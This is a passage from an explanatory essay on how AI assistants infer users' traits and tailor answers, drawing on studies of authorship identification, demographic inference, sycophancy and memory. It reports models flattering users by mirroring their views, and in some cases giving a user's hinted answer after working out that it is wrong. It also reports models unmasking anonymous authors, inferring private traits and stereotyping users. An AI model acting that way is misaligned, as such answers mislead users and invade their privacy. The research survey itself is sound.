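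Accuracy is now 74% for both groups, up from 10% for the minority but down from 90% for the majority. If developers push the assistant toward high scores as hard as before (k = 10), the share of replies that match the user's group rises from about 70% to 80%. But a fifth of the majority now get *b* almost every time because the model infers the wrong group from their wording.

### What models infer from text

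Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which the organizers had never made public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

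The models' ability to identify an author depends heavily on whether that person's writing was in their training data. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. Most people who ask for advice about a novel have published little, so an assistant can't learn their tastes by recognizing their writing. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size alone, since the models differ in their training data and in how much reasoning they do before answering.

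A model can infer a stranger's attributes without having memorized their writing. *SPARC* (2026) traces this line of work to a 2024 test on 520 real Reddit profiles. The largest recent test on conversations with assistants is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A much simpler classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model's advantage was large for country and slight for age.

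The evidence on size is mixed. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic conversations. Larger models generally inferred attributes more accurately than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than several smaller models, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

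Some clues about a user are so plain that a model's size hardly matters. In 2024, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed role-played conversations. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counting words and short letter sequences in the same conversations gave 92% to 98% accuracy. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that the model had formed a picture of its user, though it may have. A larger model could have an advantage when the clues are subtler.

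Even a correct guess about age or gender may help little, since demographic labels barely improved predictions on PRISM. Ana's clipped sentence is probably a better guide than her age to how long a reply she wants, but the tests of attribute inference don't measure how well models infer that kind of preference.

### Whether the guess changes the answer

A model can detect a clue about the user without using it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that speech models made limited use of a speaker's apparent age and gender when choosing answers. They could tailor an answer to the user's gender when told it directly, but had trouble doing so from the voice.

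Text models do respond to some indirect cues about who is asking. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as slang or a holiday associated with a demographic group, and both ended with the same request for five films. The recommendations shifted significantly for four of the nine kinds of cue in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and for seven in a 14-billion-parameter one. They also shifted for seven in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so size alone doesn't explain how many kinds of cue affect a model.

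Yan and colleagues also found a difference in the networks' internal activity that correlated with the size of the shift, by up to 0.87. Removing this difference while the model wrote its answer often weakened the effect, which is good evidence that the network was using the cue. However, the study measured how much the list of films changed and whether it matched a stereotype, and a user might have preferred the original list.

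In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students sent their everyday queries to GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, an average of about 90 each. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote explanations of political topics with and without a student's history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their views. When a model had inferred a student's politics accurately, using the history raised the ratings by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but it did not raise them when the inference was wrong. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the histories all came from conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini.

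### Sycophancy as conditioning

Jain and colleagues treat this mirroring as a kind of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or reflect their views more than is accurate or sensible. Mirroring also conditions the answer on a signal from the user. If Ana writes "I'm sure my novel will sell", her prompt differs from one written by someone with doubts. If people tend to choose answers that share their opinions, training on their choices teaches the model to find the opinion in the prompt and repeat it.

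For matters of taste, conditioning is supposed to give different users different answers. Ana should get a blunt reply if she asks for one. But the novel's chances don't depend on how confident she sounds, so she and the doubtful user need the same answer about them. A sycophantic model treats their question as two different inputs and answers each differently.

The incentive in the training data is weaker than this account may suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues graded how much answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The user's claim was often valid, so agreement was appropriate. But on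 invalid claims about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even rewards for justified agreement could teach a model that agreeing is generally rewarded.

### Whether sycophancy grows with size

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a problem that tends to grow with model size, citing this and later work.

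A larger test of factual questions suggests the opposite. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 questions to 14 open models, first alone and then with a user's correct or incorrect opinion. Every model did better with correct opinions and worse with incorrect ones, but the larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

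The kind of question may explain the difference. Seo and colleagues point out that most earlier tests used questions whose answers are open to dispute. On those, a model that reads the user better has little reason not to match them. On a factual question, its own knowledge competes with the user's opinion. Suppose there are two possible answers, users are right 80% of the time, and this user backs the wrong one. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of 60% beforehand, it should now give the user's answer 73%:

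(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

If the model had been 99% sure of the correct answer, it should have given the user's answer only 4%. Larger models know more facts, so they have less reason to defer to the user.

The models responded to opinions less sensibly than if they had followed this calculation. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points when users called themselves experts, although an expert's opinion is better evidence. Incorrect opinions lowered accuracy the most when the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was. Accuracy then fell to 28%, 29 points below the level without an opinion.

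There is also evidence that knowledge doesn't protect larger models. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found that stronger models followed wrong hints more often on a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never followed them on those problems but did so 24% to 32% of the time on easier tasks. The paper suggests that justifying a wrong answer to a hard problem takes ability that a weak model lacks. In the eight failures it examined, the model usually worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and gave the hint's answer anyway. Eight cases are few, but ignorance can't explain that pattern. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' answers. A 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive, while models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. Current evidence doesn't support a general rule that sycophancy rises or falls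 with size.

### Rare groups and wrong guesses

Reading a clue lowers a network's average loss less when few users give it. If the minority in the 70–30 example were 1% of users, knowing everyone's group would lower the average loss by about 0.025 bits instead of 0.456, so a small network may leave the clue out, like any other rare feature.

Shaham and colleagues suspected something similar in translation. They trained networks on 118,000 English–Spanish sentence pairs and about 15 million pairs in other languages. Spanish translation was somewhat better when the other data came from several languages than when it came from just one. They suggest that when one language dominates, the network gains too little in training from using the tag that identifies the rare one. They did not test this explanation separately, but the difference largely disappeared in larger networks, as would be expected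 if the small ones had been ignoring the tag.

Wrong guesses do harm that the average loss hides. In the 70–30 example with the 80% clue, a minority user whom the model mistakes for a majority one has an expected loss of 2.27 bits, compared with 1.46 if the model had been given no clue. In practice, these mistakes are systematic. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. In its written explanations, it often treated technical topics as a sign that the user was a man and contemporary interests as a sign that the user was young.

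Correcting a model's assumptions about a user may not stop it from stereotyping them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their gender and then mentioned hobbies, foods or traits stereotypically associated with another gender. All three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, drifted toward the stereotype for some users. Steering the models' internal activity toward the stated identity largely countered this, but most users can't do that themselves.

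### First messages, memory and settings

Some requests contain no clue about who is asking. If Ana and Ben open new conversations with exactly the same sentence, a network of any size receives the same input from both and cannot tell them apart. Shorter texts also generally reveal less about the writer. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of the ordinary reviews that Desai et al. collected from colleagues, but only 31% of the much shorter summary reviews, though the short ones came from just two people. When the model in Zaman and Garimella's data guessed gender and country correctly, it had usually settled on its answer within the first 5% of a history, which is more than 50 messages for a history of average length.

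Memory helps with this by carrying clues from earlier conversations into new ones. With three independent clues, each right 80% of the time, the floor in the 70–30 example would fall to about 0.64 bits and accuracy would rise to 82%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real clues overlap. Ten questions about programming, for example, aren't ten independent clues about a person's taste. Some companies already use data from outside conversations. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

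Remembering users can also make a model more sycophantic. When Jain and colleagues gave models a short memory profile of each student, overly agreeable personal advice became 45% more common with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more common with Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly with GPT-5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a synthetic user's profile directly before a question designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Such agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was 7 points, but it was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. The wide range suggests that a model can receive a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

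A personality setting avoids much of the guesswork. If Ana chooses a blunt style once, the assistant can use it from her first message in every conversation without guessing her age or gender. Because the setting covers only style, it is less likely to make the model agree with her about the novel's prospects. If she wants gentleness one day, she will have to change the setting or ask for it.

A setting also lets Ana decide what to reveal, whereas inference doesn't. A model that infers enough about Ana and Ben to serve them differently can also infer things they meant to keep private. Zaman and Garimella recovered people's country and gender even after removing what those people had said about themselves. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to name a text's author, and that rewriting the text with AI only partly hid who wrote it.
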